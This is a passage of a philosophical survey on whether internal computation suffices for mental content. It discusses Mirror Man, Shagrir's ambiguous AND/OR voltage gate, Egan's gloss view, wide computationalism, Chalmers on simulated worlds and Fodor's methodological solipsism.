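Centred worlds allow for all of this, but they do not help with Mirror Man. The left and right halves of his brain are mirror images, and each half has a thought that he would express as "Kit is human". One thought is about the philosopher Kit Fine, who is standing on one side of him, and the other is about a wax figure on his other side. The thoughts are exactly alike from the inside, so they must have the same narrow content. They also belong to the same person at the same time in the same world, yet one is true and the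 other is false.

An internalist could make truth relative to the particular thought as well. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that this makes the internalist's task too easy, because we could then give every thought the same content and attribute all differences in truth to differences between the thoughts.

Others question the Mirror Man example itself. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, asks why Mirror Man is one thinker rather than two in one body. He also doubts that we can locate separate thoughts in each half of a brain. If we ascribe beliefs to explain what a whole person does, we should assign contents to the person. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also prefers a more traditional framework, but thinks this framework strengthens the case against internalism. Jackson and Stoljar, in *Reflections on Mirror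 Man*, distinguish five interpretations of the example and argue that it does not refute internalism on any of them.

In his review of the book, also titled *Narrow Content*, Chalmers accepts that Mirror Man defeats accounts that use only Lewis's centred worlds, but he denies that this supports externalism. He imagines a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy who has two thoughts, one about each of two matching people, that the person is being observed. Someone outside the galaxy is observing only one of them. The reasoning from Mirror Man to externalism would then imply that the contents of the thinker's thoughts depend on something outside the galaxy, which is hard to believe. The thoughts differ because they are about two different people, however alike those people are. Chalmers concludes that content can depend on *which* particular things are involved, and that these things may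 be inside the thinker.

For instance, each of Mirror Man's thoughts might have a content like "the cause of this very thought is human". Duplicates would not strictly share such contents, since each would be thinking about his own thought, but the contents still would not depend on the environment. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, agree that this is still internalism. They also think the book overlooks the main internalist claim, that our thoughts really represent narrow content, whether or not it plays the other roles the book considers.

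Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have a more specific objection to Chalmers's suggestion. The thought that Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular seems a priori. But if each occurrence of the name picks out whatever caused that occurrence, the two occurrences could refer to different people. Chalmers proposes that both occurrences belong to a single mental word, and that the content concerns the cause of that word. Mirror Man's two "Kit" thoughts would then contain two different mental words.

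A combinatorial-state automaton for Mirror Man's brain would include both words, but its rules would treat them identically. On Chalmers's revised view, then, computation could give each thought a content of the form "the cause of *this* word is human", but which word "this" refers to would depend on the particular brain or machine running the computation.

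## Whether what a system computes depends on its surroundings

The limiting argument works only if internal duplicates run the same computation. If Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth compute different things, their case does not show that two people can run the same computation and have different beliefs. Some philosophers think that a system's surroundings help determine what it computes, and much of the dispute over this view concerns a very simple device.

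### A gate with two readings

Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each can have a low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) or high (7–10) voltage. Two low inputs produce a low output, two high inputs produce a high output, and any other combination produces a middle output.

To describe the gate as computing with the digits 0 and 1, we have to decide whether the middle voltage counts as 0 or 1. Low always counts as 0 and high as 1.

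| Inputs | Output | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If middle counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If middle counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate.

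Both readings of the device use the same voltages, treat inputs and outputs alike, and hold for every possible input, which distinguishes them from Searle's claim that his wall runs a word processor. The device therefore meets Chalmers's conditions for implementing an AND gate as well as those for an OR gate.

Larger machines can also have two readings. Ned Block describes an adding machine made of an AND gate and an XOR gate. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Given 1 and 1, the machine outputs 10, which is two in binary. Shagrir builds this machine from the gate above and another three-voltage gate, which is an XOR gate if middle counts as 0 and an OR gate if middle counts as 1. If middle counts as 1, the same machine consists of two OR gates and does not add. Shagrir thinks we could use such gates to build a machine of any size that implements two equally complex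 automata.

### Content as what selects the computation

Suppose you and I each have a machine that adds numbers. Mine has three-voltage gates and yours has ordinary ones, so only mine also implements the pair of OR gates. We would still say the machines perform the same computation. Shagrir concludes that when we classify a machine by what it computes, we may count only the automaton that matters for its task. Something other than the machine's internal physical properties must determine which automaton that is, because the same voltages implement both automata.

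Shagrir argues that content determines which function the gate computes. Suppose the gate is part of a sensor, and its low and middle outputs represent apples while its high outputs represent oranges. Low and middle outputs then count as the same value, so the gate computes AND. If we move the sensor to an environment where its middle outputs represent oranges, the gate computes OR, although nothing inside the sensor has changed.

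Not every change in content changes what the gate computes. If low and middle outputs came to represent green things and high outputs red things, low and middle would still share a content, so the gate would still compute AND. For Shagrir, the computation depends on which states share a content, not on what that content is. Burge, by contrast, takes any change in content to change the computation. Christopher Peacocke also makes content part of computation, holding that a system computes the content of one state from the contents of earlier states. He argues that psychology has to explain why people are in states with content, and that states without content could not explain this.

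Where Oscar thinks about water, his counterpart on Twin Earth thinks about XYZ. But whenever two of Oscar's states share a content, the corresponding states of his counterpart presumably share a content with each other too. So even if Shagrir is right that content helps determine computation, the twins seem to compute the same thing, and the limiting argument still applies to them. They compute different things only on a view like Burge's or Peacocke's.

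### Function in a larger system

Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that something outside the gate determines which computation it performs, but he thinks the determining factor is the gate's function in a larger system. Suppose the gate controls a mechanical arm that moves only when the gate's output is high. Low and middle outputs have the same effect on the arm, so we can tell that the gate computes AND without asking what the voltages represent.

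Shagrir replies that a system's function may not settle what it computes. Suppose a middle output moves the arm a little and a high output moves it a lot. Whether the gate computes AND or OR then depends on whether we count the small movement as a movement. Asking instead whether the arm reaches an apple may not help, because a small movement might reach small apples. Shagrir's claim is that nobody has shown that any account of function settles every case, which leaves open that one could.

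Shagrir also describes a case in which content and function conflict. The gate's middle and high outputs represent oranges, but only high outputs move the arm. So the gate computes OR if content determines what it computes, and AND if function does. Shagrir says OR explains how the device sorts apples from oranges, which seems right, but he allows that AND may explain when the arm moves. So perhaps the case shows only that the gate implements both automata, and that we need different ones to answer different questions.

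Even if Piccinini is right, the twins may compute the same thing. He suggests that what a cognitive system computes may depend on nothing further out than its sensory receptors and muscle fibres. These are outside the brain's computing mechanisms but inside the body, so they are the same in Oscar and his counterpart. *Miscomputing Individualistically* therefore combines Piccinini's general theory of computation with the view that internal duplicates compute the same thing. Harbecke and Shagrir (2019), in *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*, argue instead that context is essential to what a system computes.

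### Whether anything has to select it

According to Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, the gate strictly speaking computes the pattern with three values, rather than AND or OR. We simplify that pattern when we treat it as either one. On this view, the pattern depends only on structure, so internal duplicates compute the same thing.

The drawback is that the three-voltage gate never performs the same computation as an ordinary AND gate. Coelho Mollo accepts this, but Shagrir thinks it threatens the idea that different systems can share a computation at all. If the gate responded differently to 1 volt and 2 volts, it would have a different structure and so perform a different computation. This would also be awkward for computational sufficiency, which requires that a silicon system could run the same computation as a brain. A system may also have no single underlying pattern. In his earlier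 paper, Shagrir imagines a device that implements one automaton in its voltages and another in its temperature.

Chalmers can avoid these problems by accepting that the gate implements all the automata in question. Your adding machine and mine have a computation in common because both implement the adder. We don't also have to say which of my machine's automata is *the* computation it performs.

Shagrir agrees that what a system implements does not depend on content. He also points out that a defender of computational sufficiency can restate the thesis as saying that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind. This seems to me the natural reading of Chalmers's thesis. On that reading, the gate poses no problem for the assumption that duplicates compute the same thing.

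One strange consequence is that a single system might have two minds at once. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that if some automaton is sufficient for a mind, a system of three-voltage gates could implement it together with an equally complex automaton, which might be sufficient for another mind. He also describes a gate that is an AND gate whether a middle input counts as 0 or as 1. A system of such gates might implement the same automaton twice at once, in different states, so that one mind might see a red ball while the other saw a blue one.

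Chalmers had already accepted that one physical system could have two minds, for example if a powerful computer ran two AI programs. Shagrir thinks this makes computational sufficiency less plausible, partly because the additional mind would be deluded and have no effect on anything. That may be a reason to doubt the thesis, but not to think that internal duplicates implement different automata.

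### Marr's theory of vision

Burge bases his case on David Marr's influential theory of how the visual system works out three-dimensional shapes from two-dimensional images, rather than on invented gates. The images alone do not determine the shapes, so the system also relies on assumptions that generally hold in our environment. One of these, due to Shimon Ullman, is that if a set of moving points can be interpreted as a rigid body in exactly one way, then the points belong to that body. Ullman proved that three views of four points that do not lie in one plane are enough to determine the points' three-dimensional structure if they belong to a rigid body. The method works well because most things around us are rigid.

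Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, sets out Burge's argument, which we can shorten as follows:

1. Marr's theory identifies some visual states by what they represent.
2. What these states represent depends on what normally causes them in the person's environment.
3. In a different environment, perhaps with different laws of optics, other things could normally cause the same physical states.
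4. So people who are physically alike could be in different visual states according to the theory.

For example, a state that represents the edges of objects here might represent shadows in another environment.

Gabriel Segal rejects the second step. He agrees that Marr's theory is about states with content, but thinks their content is narrow and so does not change with the environment. On his view, the state in the example might represent something general enough to include both edges and shadows. Egan objects that such a content would have to include every possible normal cause of the state. She doubts that it would explain anything that a feature of the image itself could not explain equally well.

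Egan thinks the argument fails at the first step. If someone were moved to an environment where Burge would say that her visual states had different contents, Marr's theory would still be true of her, because her visual system would perform the same calculations in the same way. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) gives the example of a mechanism that calculates depth from the differences between the images in the two eyes. If light travelled along bent paths, the mechanism would compute the same mathematical function, but the results would no longer be depths. According to Egan, Marr's theory specifies only the mathematical function and how the system computes it.

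### Content as a gloss

Marr describes visual states as representing properties such as depth and the orientation of surfaces. Egan calls such descriptions a *gloss*, an interpretation that accompanies the theory but is not part of it. The gloss connects the theory to our original question of how people see depth. We cannot answer that question with a mathematical function until we learn that some of its values correspond to depth in our environment.

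Egan supports this by pointing to how Marr assigns contents. When a structure in the visual system reliably correlates with some feature of the surroundings, Marr says it represents that feature. But some structures, called zero-crossings, correspond to sudden changes of intensity in the image but not to any easily described feature of the surroundings. Marr says these represent only something in the image. Egan concludes that Marr chose whichever content was most useful for explaining what the system does.

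Her account also lets her reply to Peacocke. She agrees that psychology has to explain states with content, but denies that the states that explain them must have their contents essentially. A calculation can explain how someone sees depth if we also specify which of its values correspond to depth in that person's environment.

Egan concludes that twins on Earth and Twin Earth are computational duplicates whose states may have different wide contents, as the limiting argument requires. But she also thinks the contents we assign depend partly on what we want to explain. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, she clarifies that the causal relations between internal states and things like stimuli belong to the theory, and only content is a gloss. Egan is writing about content in cognitive science, but if everyday beliefs were similar, whether the twins believed the same thing might depend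 partly on our purposes, as Putnam's remarks about translation also suggested.

### Egan and Shagrir on sensors and arms

Egan defends this position again in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Shagrir replies in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* with a simpler gate that has only high and low voltages. Its output is high when at least one input is high. If high counts as 1, it is an OR gate. If low counts as 1, it is an AND gate, because the output is low only when both inputs are low.

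Shagrir imagines connecting this gate to two pressure sensors and an arm in two ways. In one arrangement, high voltages represent pressure, and the arm moves when either sensor detects it. In the other, low voltages represent pressure, and the arm moves only when both sensors detect it. Although the gate is the same, OR explains the arm's movements in the first arrangement, while AND explains them in the second. Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If he is right and content is only a gloss, then computation is partly a gloss too.

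Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant difference is causal. She thinks that describing how the gate behaves at each voltage settles everything about its computation. She seems right that we can explain when the arm moves without saying that any voltage represents pressure. But on her own view, a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a system computes, and the gate's behaviour fits both OR and AND. She could say that the connections to the sensors and the arm determine which function the gate computes, but then the gate's own organisation would not be enough to determine it.

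The limiting argument doesn't depend much on who is right. If the gate, sensors and arm are all parts of a robot, the two arrangements are two robots with different wiring, so they aren't internal duplicates.

### An argument from colour vision

Richmond's *Computational Externalism* offers a real example in place of such toy ones. Male squirrel monkeys normally have two types of cone, the cells in the retina that respond to different wavelengths of light, so their colour vision has two dimensions where ours has three. In 2009, researchers used a virus to give adult males the gene for an additional light-sensitive pigment. The monkeys gained a third dimension of colour vision as soon as enough cones contained the pigment. Most researchers think this was too soon for the circuits behind the cones to have rewired.

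Scientists nevertheless describe these circuits as computing something new. On one account, certain cells originally computed M − S, the difference between signals from medium-wavelength cones (M) and short-wavelength cones (S). After some cones began to respond to long wavelengths (L), some of these cells computed M − (S + L) and others L − (S + M).

Richmond asks why these count as new computations. Having another type of cone is not enough, since many women have four or five types and apparently perform the same colour computations as everyone else. Richmond argues that facts about the inside of the animal are unlikely to explain it. A more promising answer is that the monkeys can now respond to differences in their environment that they could not respond to before.

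A defender of Chalmers could answer that the circuits implemented the same automaton all along. An automaton's rules cover inputs that never arrive, so they can also cover the signals that arrived only when the cones changed. Richmond would object that scientists do not describe monkeys with two types of cone as already performing the computations for three. This is a good point about how scientists use the word "computation", but Chalmers's thesis is about what a system implements.

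The monkeys before and after the treatment are not internal duplicates, because their cones differ. Richmond recognises this and defines externalism about computation differently, as the view that facts about a system's environment help determine what it computes. Richmond finds it more plausible that these facts concern all the environments of interest to cognitive science, not just the current one. On that version, a system computes the same thing wherever we put it, so Oscar and his counterpart would compute the same thing.

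### If computation is wide

If Burge or Peacocke is right, the twins compute different things because their thoughts have different contents. The limiting argument would then fail as stated, and it might be true that any two systems running the same computation have thoughts with the same contents.

This would not help Chalmers much. His case for computational sufficiency depends on a causal organisation that a brain and a silicon system could share whatever their surroundings. If computation also depends on surroundings, a silicon system could have exactly the brain's organisation and still not perform the same computation. We could also restate the limiting argument in terms of internal organisation instead of computation, since Oscar and his counterpart share that organisation but not their beliefs.

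The claim that computation is sufficient for content would also become less interesting. Suppose someone says that a banknote's design is enough to make it money, but counts having come from a central bank as part of the design. The claim is true only because of what they include in the design. Similarly, if a process is a certain computation partly because of its content, then any process running the same computation will, unsurprisingly, have the same content.

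Piccinini makes a related objection, that it is circular to explain content by computation and computation by content. Shagrir replies that a theory can avoid the circle by also explaining the relevant contents in non-mental terms. But then the theory needs something like the causal and historical theories that the Swampman case tests, so computation alone does not explain content.

Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) says that when only content could determine which of two automata a system computes, and the relevant internal states have no content, what the system computes is indeterminate. Swampman's brain would implement every automaton that Davidson's did. But if Millikan is right that Swampman's states have no content, then where these automata conflicted, there might be no fact about which of them he was computing.

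## Computations that include the environment

Burge and Shagrir think a person's surroundings help determine what she computes, but on their views the computing still happens inside her. *Wide computationalism* is the view that some of the computing happens outside her. A computation can still be just a pattern of causal interaction, as it is for Chalmers, but the system with this pattern may include paper, tools or other parts of the environment. So even if no computation inside Oscar is enough for his belief about water, a larger one that includes some of his surroundings might be.

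### Wilson's argument

Wilson (1994), in *Wide Computationalism*, responds to an argument for individualism in psychology, the view that internal duplicates must share all the states that psychologists study:

1. Cognitive psychology classifies mental states and processes only by their computational properties.
2. If an individual instantiates a computational state or process, it supervenes on her intrinsic physical states.
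3. So every mental state or process that cognitive psychology classifies supervenes on the intrinsic physical states of the person concerned.

Wilson rejects premise 2, which is close to the first premise of the limiting argument. Egan had defended premise 2 from how computational theories identify symbols. A mapping sorts a system's physical features into types, which count as symbols, and two systems compute the same thing if they perform the same operations on the same symbols. Egan concluded that molecular duplicates are computational duplicates. Wilson replies that this follows only if the system is the individual, and that the mapping can include features of the environment. Segal treated whether people and their surroundings form integrated computational systems as an empirical question, and thought that they do not.

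Premise 2 may survive Wilson's objection if it is read strictly. The premise concerns only states that individuals instantiate, and Wilson says that a wide computational state belongs to the larger system and that no individual instantiates it. But on this reading the premise does not cover every state that psychologists study, so the argument still fails. The limiting argument avoids this problem because it concludes only that no *internal* computation is enough.

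### Long multiplication

Wilson's simplest example is multiplication on paper. Suppose Anna multiplies 34 by 27:

1. She reads the 4 and the 7, remembers that their product is 28, and writes an 8 with a small 2 to carry.
2. She multiplies 3 by 7 to get 21, reads the small 2, adds it, and writes 23 beside the 8. The first row is now 238.
3. In the second row, she writes a 0, then works out 2 × 4 and 2 × 3, which makes 680.
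4. She adds the two rows column by column and writes 918.

A combinatorial-state automaton for this process would have an element for each square of the paper, as well as elements for the step Anna has reached and the digits she has in mind. Its transitions are of four kinds:

| Transition | Where it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | From paper to head | The written 4 causes Anna to think of 4 |
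| Recalling | Inside the head | Thinking of 4 and 7 leads her to think of 28 |
| Writing | From head to paper | Thinking of 28 leads her to write an 8 |
| Storing | On the paper | The 8 stays an 8 until she needs it |

By the time Anna finishes the second row, she may have forgotten the first. If someone had changed the first row to 288 while she was looking away, she would have written 968 as her answer. So just before she looks back, she could have an internal duplicate who is about to get a different answer. The two women are in the same internal state, but the larger systems that include their sheets of paper are in different states.

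### A wide mechanism in bats

Wilson's account of implementation resembles Chalmers's. Kersten (2016), in *A Mechanistic Account of Wide Computationalism*, objects that such accounts also count the weather and respiration as computing. He therefore combines wide computationalism with Piccinini's theory, which sets three conditions, none of them about location. A computing system must have parts organised to perform some function. It must turn inputs into outputs according to a mathematical rule. In doing so, it must respond only to features that could occur in many materials, such as the order of digits in a string, and not to the ink the digits are written in.

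Kersten's main example is how bats detect objects by listening to the echoes of their own calls. A bat locates an object horizontally using differences in the timing and intensity of the echo, and vertically using the shape of its ears, which filter the sound and so change the strength of different frequencies. Its brain then processes the result. Kersten argues that the brain could not do this alone, and that the mechanism includes the brain, ears and sound together. This mechanism computes a function from sounds to representations of where objects are, and it responds only to the structure in the sound that carries this information.

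This example supports wide computationalism less than it might seem to, because a bat's ears are part of the bat. Internal duplicates would have the same ears, so only the sound counts as external. Kersten's other example, a blind person finding her way with a cane, at least includes a separate object.

### Objections to enlarging the system

Something can affect a computation without being part of the system that performs it. Ants use the position of the sun to navigate, but it would be odd to call the sun part of an ant's navigation system. Kersten answers that the parts of the bat's mechanism are highly organised, and that sound and ears transform information as well as deliver it to the brain. This answer works better for Anna's paper than for the bat's echoes, because Anna arranges her digits in columns so that she can use them later, while the tree that returns an echo isn't organised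 for anything. The objection matters less on Chalmers's account of implementation, because Anna and her paper together implement an automaton whether or not they form a single cognitive system.

An individualist could also grant that the larger system computes but say that its inner part is enough to explain behavior. Anna's internal automaton has a rule for every digit she might read. If we treat the paper as a source of inputs, these rules explain everything she writes. Wilson discusses the same objection to his account of animal navigation, which draws on Charles Gallistel's research. Gallistel thinks that animals navigate mainly by internal maps, so an individualist can say that psychology should study only the maps and how the animal uses them. Wilson replies that animals periodically correct their maps against their surroundings, and that wide computationalism can explain these corrections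 in the same way as the rest of navigation. But an individualist can also explain them computationally, by treating each correction as a response to an input.

A better reply is that the inner part may explain each step without explaining the ability. According to *The Narrow Conception of Computational Psychology*, early computer models of problem solving simulated a search inside the head, so they missed how people simplify a problem by moving objects around. Similarly, Anna's internal rules do not explain how she can multiply numbers too long for her to keep in mind. To explain that, we need to mention the paper she writes on.

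The most important objection for beliefs is that a wider system does not automatically have wider content. Wilson (2000), in *The Mind beyond Itself*, distinguishes two ways for a state to be wide. A state is *taxonomically* wide if we classify it partly by its surroundings, as externalists do with a belief about water. It is *locationally* wide if it belongs to a system that extends beyond the individual. Anna's use of paper makes her calculation locationally wide, but that doesn't settle what the calculation is about. If she is working out how many litres of water she needs, her counterpart on Twin Earth could write the same digits while working out how many litres of XYZ she needs, and the two systems of person and paper would perform the same computation.

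Segal's version of this worry is that marks on paper have content only because people give it to them, while real cognition requires states with their own content. Kersten replies that computation involves structure as well as any content it may have, and that this structure can extend beyond the individual. This may be enough to defend wide computation, but it doesn't explain where content comes from. To distinguish the twins' beliefs, a wide computation would have to include what those beliefs are about.

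### One automaton for a whole world

Suppose a single automaton includes Oscar, everyone he knows and all the liquid in the lakes. If it is detailed enough to include chemistry, Earth and Twin Earth do not both implement it. Even in 1750, an electric current would have broken the two planets' liquids down into different substances, so no automaton with rules for the current's effects fits both planets. The automaton could also distinguish the actual and counterfactual communities in Burge's arthritis example, because their doctors use the word "arthritis" differently.

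However, an automaton does not specify what its parts are made of. A computer that simulated Earth in enough detail would implement the same automaton, with patterns of bits where Earth has water. If computation is enough for a mind, the simulation would contain an Oscar who thinks "water is wet", and we can ask what his thought is about.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam discussed a similar case, in which a brain has always been in a vat, connected to a computer that sends it the signals a normal brain would receive. Putnam argued that this brain could not truly think that it was a brain in a vat. Its word "brain" lacks the causal connection to brains that our word has, so it doesn't refer to them. But the word might refer to something in the computer, in which case the brain could have many true beliefs.

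Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, agrees that these beliefs would be mostly true but does not think Putnam's appeal to causes can establish it. The word "phlogiston", for a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, had plenty of causal connections to the world and still referred to nothing. Chalmers instead asks what you should conclude if you learned that you had always been connected to a simulation of an entire world. He says you should accept three things:

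- A computation underlies physical processes, as physics underlies chemistry.
- Your mind is outside physical space but interacts with things in it.
- Beings outside physical space created it.

These would be surprising discoveries, but none of them implies that there are no tables or lakes. Chalmers compares them to quantum mechanics, which changed what people believed about the underlying nature of tables without showing that tables don't exist. So the right conclusion would be that water exists and is made of bits.

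He assumes that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could also underlie real physics, regardless of how or why it was implemented. But he adds that the computation must be connected to someone's experiences in the right way; otherwise it is only a simulation. He allows that the people in the simulation might also be simulated, with no brains outside it. Their beliefs would also be mostly true, provided computation is enough for a mind.

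### Water, simulated water or nothing

Suppose someone has always been in a simulation, but we are not in one. On Chalmers's account, her word "water" refers to simulated water, just as the word on Twin Earth refers to XYZ. When she thinks there is water in her glass, she is right if her simulated glass contains simulated water.

Someone who had joined a simulation recently would still be thinking about real water. In Chalmers's example, someone connects you to a simulation without your knowledge, and you seem to fly to Las Vegas. Your belief that you are in Las Vegas is false, because you are still thinking of the city outside the simulation. So two people could now be internally alike and connected to matching simulations but think about different things, because only one of them grew up outside.

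The programmers might also have taught the simulated people English, so that their word "water" came from speakers who drank H2O. If Evans is right about "Madagascar", the word would probably come to refer to simulated water anyway, since simulated water would be the main source of the beliefs they used the word to express.

Some philosophers, including Terence Horgan, deny that beliefs in a simulation would be mostly true. Horgan holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties. He argues that a brain in a vat attributes these properties to its surroundings, where nothing has them in the right arrangement, so its beliefs are systematically false. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers replies by comparing space to colour. We experience apples as having a simple quality of redness that physicists do not find in them, but apples are still red, because "red" applies to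 whatever property plays the right role. Chalmers thinks spatial words work the same way. Horgan accepts a similar account of colour judgments but not of spatial ones.

Christopher Peacocke questions whether playing the role of space is enough for being space. He imagines a two-dimensional world of sounds in which sounds affect each other only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then has some of the causal role of a third dimension, but it does not seem to be one. Chalmers replies that if pitch also caused people's experiences of depth, they should conclude that their third dimension consists of pitch. He finds the case less clear if pitch plays no part in their spatial experience. If experience is needed to settle what spatial words refer to, a computation would have to supply that experience as well as the causal pattern of the environment.

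Simulated people seem able to think about water even if the simulation is crude, though this is easier to doubt than when the simulation is detailed. Suppose it keeps track of lakes and glasses but not molecules, so samples of simulated water share no hidden structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* describes a theory on which a natural-kind word presupposes such a structure, and if there is none, people who use the word only seem to express a thought. On a rival theory, "cat" would still be true of cats if we discovered that they were robots. The rival theory seems better here, since people in the simulation could use "water" sensibly to ask for a drink. Chalmers likewise thinks that the objects around them would exist, and that only their scientific beliefs about what those objects are made of would be false.

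### How much content this recovers

Chalmers thinks that some words, such as "friend", "action" and "philosopher", keep their meaning inside a simulation because they are not open to Twin Earth cases. Someone in a simulation could therefore believe that she has friends, and her belief would have exactly the same content as ours.

Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, points out that "desert" and "city", like "friend", seem to apply to things because of what those things do. Suppose a brain in a vat in Tucson thinks that it is not in a desert city. If its words mean what ours do, the thought seems false, whatever the simulation is like. Chalmers could answer that the brain is in Tucson but the person is not. He draws the same distinction in reply to the objection that the brain is alone in a dark room. Hanley also considers that all such words might apply only to things of the right underlying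 kind, so that "city" in a simulation would mean simulated city. In that case, people in the simulation would share far fewer contents with us.

If a simulation implements the automaton for Oscar's whole world, Oscar and his simulated counterpart use "water" to think about corresponding parts of their worlds, and whenever one is right that there is water in his glass, so is the other. But Oscar is thinking about H2O, and his counterpart is thinking about a pattern of bits. In Chalmers's terms, their thoughts have the same narrow content but different wide contents. So even a computation that includes a whole world isn't enough for a belief about water, unless a liquid made of bits would count as the same liquid.

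The automaton's rules and present state also do not determine its past. To distinguish the newcomer to a simulation from the lifelong resident, or Davidson from Swampman, we would have to specify the whole sequence of states that led to the present one. That sequence could include a history of learning and natural selection, and so might satisfy Dretske or Millikan.

Chalmers already accepted that computation plus environment could be enough for wide content. Wide computationalism adds that some of what the environment contributes is also a matter of organisation. Earth differs in organisation from Twin Earth, but not from a simulation of Earth. Wide computationalism also makes the requirement much harder to meet, because a robot with Oscar's internal organisation would implement only a small part of the automaton. If someone built the robot on Twin Earth, it would still lack Oscar's belief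 about water.

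## How wide content can explain what a local mechanism does

A robot with Oscar's internal organisation, built on Twin Earth, would lack his belief about water, but it would walk to the tap just as he does. This is awkward for externalists, because we normally explain Oscar's walk by what he believes and wants. The problem has four steps:

1. A person's movements result from what is going on inside her and the signals that reach her.
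2. So internal duplicates who receive the same signals move in the same way.
3. Internal duplicates can have beliefs with different wide contents.
4. So the wide content of a belief seems to make no difference to how anyone moves.

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo calls this the threat from within. He quotes Jaegwon Kim, who asks how facts about A that depend on remote places and times could help explain what A does now.

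If wide content never explained behaviour, an internalist could say that beliefs are whatever states do explain it, and that duplicates share those states. The limiting argument would then be only about a way of describing beliefs.

### Methodological solipsism

Fodor based a research programme on similar reasoning in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980). He argued that if thinking is computation, mental processes respond only to the form of mental representations, as a calculator responds to which keys someone presses and not to what she is counting. What a representation refers to, or whether it is true, can't affect the process unless it also affects the form. He concluded that psychologists should study thinking as if nothing existed outside the thinker. This *methodological solipsism* is only a research policy, and Fodor did not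 doubt that other things exist.

One of Fodor's examples was a program by Terry Winograd that took orders in English to move blocks around. The blocks existed only in a simulation, and Fodor compared the program to a computer that dreams it is a robot. Someone who wants to know how the program works can ignore the fact that the blocks aren't real.

Fodor also thought the alternative was impractical. To find laws about how people's thoughts relate to salt, psychologists would need the chemists' account of salt. Since people can think about anything, psychologists would have to wait for every other science to finish. This seems exaggerated, because psychologists can study how people respond to salt without knowing much chemistry.

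Stephen Stich similarly held that psychologists should ignore any difference between people that does not show up in their current internal physical states. He concluded that content has no place in a mature cognitive science. Fodor wanted to keep explanations that appeal to belief and desire, so he needed narrow content. As Macdonald (1998) points out in *Externalism and Norms*, Fodor still accepted that beliefs have wide contents and denied only that a scientific psychology should classify them that way.

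In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor argued that wide content is irrelevant to the causal powers of a brain state, using an analogy with a coin. He called every particle in the universe an H-particle if his coin is heads up, and a T-particle if it is tails up. Turning the coin over changes every H-particle into a T-particle, but this doesn't matter to physics because the particles behave as before.

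But sciences use many relational properties. A planet must have a star to orbit, and Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, gives the concepts of a species, a criminal and a taboo as further examples. He argues that "causal powers" has two senses. In the first, a thing's causal powers depend only on what is inside it, and many sciences do not classify things by powers of this kind. In the second, they can also depend on the thing's relations. Sciences may classify things by these powers, but two things that are identical inside can differ in them.

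An individualist could answer that relational classifications are provisional. Physicists replaced weight, which depends on gravity, with mass, which doesn't. Similarly, we might first notice that many victims of the Hiroshima bombing had a certain cancer and later explain the cancer by damage to their cells. Wilson accepts that relational classifications are sometimes replaced in this way but thinks the individualist needs the controversial claim that they generally are. The damage explains why each person became ill, but we still need the bomb to explain why so many people in one city had such damage.

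### Drinking water and drinking XYZ

Some externalists point out that the twins make the same movements but do different things. Oscar drinks water and his counterpart drinks XYZ, as Christopher Peacocke observed in 1981. If psychology explains actions and not just movements, the behaviour it explains differs between the twins.

Gaukroger (2016), in *Why Broad Content Can't Influence Behaviour*, replies that this difference comes from where the twins are. If someone secretly swapped them, Oscar would drink XYZ and his counterpart would drink water, though each would still have the beliefs he grew up with. To compare what two things can do, we have to put them in the same circumstances. For example, an unplugged toaster has the same power to make toast as a plugged-in one.

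Burge (1989) describes a case where the twins seem to be in the same circumstances. They are both on a spaceship that carries equal amounts of H2O and XYZ. Chloe knows which planet each man comes from, so when each asks for "water", she brings H2O to Oscar and XYZ to his counterpart. The same sounds have different effects, apparently because the men want different things.

Gaukroger answers that Chloe has observed where the men lived, not what they think. If they changed places without her noticing, she would bring each the wrong drink. Gaukroger also says it would be absurd if thoughts about XYZ had the power to get someone punched, as they might if Chloe hated people from Twin Earth. This is less convincing, since ordinary objects such as toasters also have odd powers in odd circumstances. But Gaukroger's first point seems right, because Chloe would treat Oscar the same way if she knew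 his history and had no view about his thoughts.

Frederick Adams suggests that Oscar and his counterpart still perform different actions when both drink XYZ, because an intention is part of an intentional action and only Oscar intends to drink water. Gaukroger objects that this assumes intentions have wide content, which is part of what is in dispute. Externalists can reply that Twin Earth already supports that assumption, and that they are only explaining how it fits with behaviour. Even so, saying that Oscar's action was an attempt to drink water because he intended to drink water explains very little.

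Fodor turned this complaint into a test in *A Modal Argument for Narrow Content* (1991), which Baker sets out in *Content and Context* (1994). The test applies to two causes that differ in one property and whose effects differ as a result. According to Fodor, the causes differ in causal power only if it is *not* a conceptual truth that a difference of this kind in causes leads to that kind of difference in effects. Wide content fails the test because it is a conceptual truth that thoughts about water lead to water-related actions, while thoughts about XYZ lead to XYZ-related ones. Being a planet passes because astronomers had to discover how planets move.

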